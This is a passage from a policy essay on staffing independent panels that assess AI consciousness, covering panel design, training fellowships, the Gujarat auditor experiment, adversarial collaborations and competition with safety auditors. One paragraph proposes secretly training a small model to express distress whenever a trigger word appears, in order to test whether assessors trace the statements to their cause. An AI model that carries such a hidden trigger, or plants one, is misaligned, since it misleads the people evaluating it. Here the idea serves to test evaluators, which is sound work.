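Choosing indicators is mostly a job for consciousness scientists, who know what each theory requires. Turning an indicator into something a tester can measure is harder. Butlin and Lappas point out that some of the fourteen indicators use terms with no agreed operational definition, such as "belief". An engineer might propose that a model believes something if it gives the same answer however the question is worded. A consciousness scientist could accept that test without knowing that developers train models to answer some questions consistently. Someone who knew both fields would be more likely to spot the problem before testing began.

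Running the tests requires technical skill but not a view about consciousness. An engineer following written instructions can record a model's internal activity or repeat an interview a thousand times with different wording.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour at Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations. Senior experts set the standards, and a largely separate group of specialists applies them. When the specialists judged whether AI answers about the news were neutral, their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An automated judge matched the experts' consensus fairly well, so AI could do some of the routine scoring. A consciousness panel should still check a sample by hand, because the automated judge would itself be some developer's product.

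When specialists keep disagreeing, Forum AI assumes the rule is probably ambiguous and rewrites it. That would work for a question such as whether a model contradicted itself in an interview. But disagreement about whether the model feels anything may come from a dispute between theories, which rewording the rule would not settle. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite research showing that expert intuition is reliable only when people can practise and learn from feedback, which assessors don't get on their verdicts.

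A person with both skills adds most when interpreting the results. Two specialists could split this work, as they could with Anthropic's study of a possible global workspace, but neither could be sure that they had asked the other the right questions.

A statistician or a philosopher of science can check the reasoning without deep knowledge of either specialty, because they can notice a missing control or a conclusion stronger than its evidence.

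### A panel of seven

A panel built around these tasks needs only one member with both skills.

| Seat | Knowledge required | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Weighing disputed evidence | Checks the reasoning and runs the meetings |
| First consciousness scientist | Theories on which the right computation is enough | Chooses indicators and interprets results |
| Second consciousness scientist | Theories on which consciousness needs a living body | Chooses indicators and interprets results |
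| First technical specialist | The internal workings of models | Designs and supervises internal tests |
| Second technical specialist | Training and behaviour of models | Designs and supervises interviews and behavioural tests |
| Statistician | Experimental design | Looks for missing controls and chance results |
| Bridge member | Both fields | Turns indicators into tests and leads the interpretation |

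A second expert in both fields, from outside the panel, could read the interpretation before publication so that the panel depends less on its bridge member. Five such panels would then need 35 members and five outside readers, but only ten of these 40 people would have to know both fields.

This design also lets the organiser be strict about developer ties for most of the other six seats and reserve the panel's waiver for the bridge member. The specialist in internal workings may have to be an exception to that strictness.

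Several organisations can share an assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that safety auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack a skill. For example, a university group could choose the indicators and an engineering firm could run the tests, provided one named person is responsible for connecting the two.

### What training schemes are adding

Several schemes aim to enlarge the field. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 24 July 2026, calls "the small number of people working on this topic" the main bottleneck. It offers research fellowships of one to two years at $55,000 to $150,000 a year, career development fellowships of a few months to a year, and grants, typically of $50,000 to $2 million, for new projects and organisations. It sets no number of places.

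The research fellowships are for people with doctorates or equivalent experience in fields such as computer science, neuroscience and law. They suit a panel short of members who know both AI and consciousness science, because a neuroscientist can spend the two years learning how language models work, or a computer scientist can learn consciousness science. But a fellow who starts in early 2027 won't be ready to serve as an assessor until 2029.

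Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* describes an earlier round that Longview offered with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. The 2026 call also allows funding for internships and hires at existing AI organisations, so some of the money meant to enlarge the field could give people new ties. A panel should record each assessor's host organisation as well as their funder.

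Eleos also trains people. In the Digital Minds Newsletter, Will, Mitch and colleagues list three Eleos staff, Campbell, Plunkett and Butlin, as mentors on MATS fellowships in summer and autumn 2026. Campbell's stream focuses on "Founding and Field-Building", according to MATS, so it may produce more organisers than assessors. Neither source gives the number of places. Because Eleos, Campbell and Plunkett all have ties to developers, a trainee who later joins a panel should declare their mentor.

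Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer programme at the US university on AI and data ethics. Professors Katie Creel and John Basl lead it for graduate students in ethics and philosophy of science. The article doesn't give dates or the number of places. It says the programme prepares philosophers to supply skills AI firms want, so some graduates may go straight to developers. Nine weeks could teach a philosopher to follow a technical argument, but probably not to run or judge experiments on a model's internals.

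Training helps panels only if some of the trainees stay independent. If, hypothetically, the schemes produced ten qualified people a year and developers hired four, the pool of people without current ties would grow by six. Schemes should therefore report where their graduates work, not just how many they train. Variety matters too, and Longview's fellows are all invited to the same annual summit at New York University.

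### How Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

A panel can also change who chooses and pays its assessors without barring anyone. The best test of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor they chose and paid.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system worked badly even though audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Of the auditors' readings, 29% falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average,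 usually less than a proper audit would cost, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
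- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers calculated accuracy from the gap between the two readings for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of recheck readings

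Averaging these gaps gave each auditor a score, and a score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the rechecks on average.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that cut came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

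Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding better or more honest auditors. This is encouraging for a small field that may have nobody else to appoint.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. But Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on each other. For instance, a flat fee from a central fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

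### Using a lottery and a central fund

A consciousness panel could copy the random assignment and the central payment. Developers would pay into a fund they don't control, and the organiser would fill each seat by drawing at random from the qualified people whose ties don't disqualify them. Developers could no longer pick sympathetic assessors, and assessors would not win more work by being lenient. At an illustrative fee of $20,000 per member, five seven-member panels a year would cost the fund $700,000.

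Choosing assessors by lottery changes little when only two people qualify for a seat, and it can't correct a bias that most of the pool shares. Assessors may also still hope for a job at the developer, so the panel would still need a waiting period before departing members could work there.

Gujarat also had the advantage of a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An AI developer that disliked the assessor drawn for it could leave the fund and hire its own. The panel could publish which developers had joined or left, but the scheme would work much better if large customers or a government insisted that developers take part.

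### Checking work when nobody knows the true answer

The rechecks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same spot with the same methods, but a second consciousness panel would supply only another opinion. If the two panels disagreed, that wouldn't show which was closer to the truth. Paying assessors to agree would be worse than not checking at all, because it would reward them for guessing what their colleagues will say.

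Others can check the answers to some parts of an assessment. A second engineer can rerun an experiment, and another scorer can mark the same interview transcripts without seeing the first scores. The organiser could have a random fifth of this work rechecked, as in Gujarat, and tell assessors beforehand that it will do so.

The organiser could also test assessors on cases where it already knows the answer. For example, it might secretly train a small model to express distress whenever a certain word appears, then ask assessors to find out why the model does this. An assessor who took the distress at face value would miss the training that caused it. The test would measure how well assessors trace a model's statements to their causes, but not whether they can recognise consciousness.

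Any bonus should be small and cover only work that can be checked. A large bonus might encourage assessors to focus on that work and rush the interpretation.

### Getting rival theorists to agree on a test

Another way to limit bias is to have people with opposing views commit to predictions before they see the results. In an adversarial collaboration, rival theorists agree on an experiment, state what each theory predicts and decide which results would count against it. The Cogitate Consortium, a large group of consciousness researchers, did this for global workspace theory and integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself.

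*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Supporters of both theories helped write it. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. They showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people while recording their brain activity. They used a third of the data to settle their methods and the rest for the final test.

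Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results.

| Question | Global workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a necessary part | Mainly at the back | Both areas held information about the type of image, but the front held little about which way it faced |
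| What happens while an image stays in view? | Brief bursts at the front when it appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | Activity at the back lasted, and the front showed no general burst when the image disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | The front with visual areas | Areas at the back with each other, for as long as the image lasts | The front synchronised with early visual areas, but the lasting synchrony at the back was missing |

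Both theories got some predictions right but failed tests that their own supporters had agreed to. Without the written commitments, either side could have said afterwards that it never expected the results that failed to appear. A consciousness panel has the same problem if its members see how a model performs before deciding how strictly to interpret a theory.

The study didn't settle the dispute. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of global workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that the three predictions were peripheral to the theories. Ferrante and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a theorist could change the claim about brain areas and keep the theory's central idea.

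That limitation matters more for AI. A language model has no prefrontal cortex, so an assessor has to rely on the central idea, which the experiment couldn't test directly. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, but those animals have brains that can be compared with ours. Two theories are also a small part of the field. PsyPost's *consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions one review that listed 22 theories based on brain biology and a broader count of more than 200.

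A panel could still use the method on a small scale. Before a test, each member would write down how much more likely a certain result would be if the model were conscious than if it were not. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and it determines how far the result should move the member:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one member starts with a 20% probability that the system is conscious, which is odds of 0.25, and gives the result a likelihood ratio of 3. The new odds are 0.75, or a probability of about 43%. A colleague who thinks only living things can be conscious starts at 2%, gives the same result a ratio of 1, and stays at 2%. Before either member had a result to defend, readers would learn that the test can't resolve this disagreement.

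Written predictions don't remove financial conflicts of interest. Two rival theorists might both hope to work for the developer whose model they are testing, and agree on a test the model is likely to pass. Someone without ties to the developer should therefore approve and run the tests. The tests should also be ready before a new model arrives, because the process can take years. Cogitate's results came out more than two years after its published plan.

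### Competition from safety auditing

Panels will have to compete with safety auditors for some of the same people. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will hire them "to monitor model safety", with no mention of consciousness or welfare.

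If each of the six companies needed an audit team as big as METR's group of six at Anthropic, that would take 36 people. METR has a staff of 35, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Business Insider report. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year and still couldn't hire enough people, though its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money. That salary is more than three times Longview's largest fellowship and well above what Eleos spent in all of 2024.

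Demand for auditors may grow further. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) finds that too few people have the skills required by the strongest proposals, such as one in Massachusetts, and warns that training more could take longer than many expect.

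Competition with safety auditors for staff will be strongest for a consciousness panel's two technical specialists and its bridge member, since auditors have less use for a specialist in theories of consciousness. A panel that can't match the auditors' salaries could offer part-time work and let people publish what they find, which may appeal to university researchers. It could also ask safety auditors to share interview transcripts or run a few extra tests while they have access to a model, so that the panel needs fewer engineers of its own.

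Such help would create another tie to developers, because the six companies have agreed to hire their own auditors, much as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The panel should write the extra tests itself and have someone outside the audit rerun a sample of them.

Assessors who take no money from developers may still not be trusted by the public. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A panel could add such ties to its register, but belonging to a movement is a much weaker reason to exclude someone than having a contract with the developer.

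In the longer run, safety auditing could widen the pool of independent assessors. It will teach more people outside developers how current models work, and some of them may later learn consciousness science. It also gives technical experts other well-paid work, so assessors would have less reason to hope for a job at the developer whose model they are reviewing.
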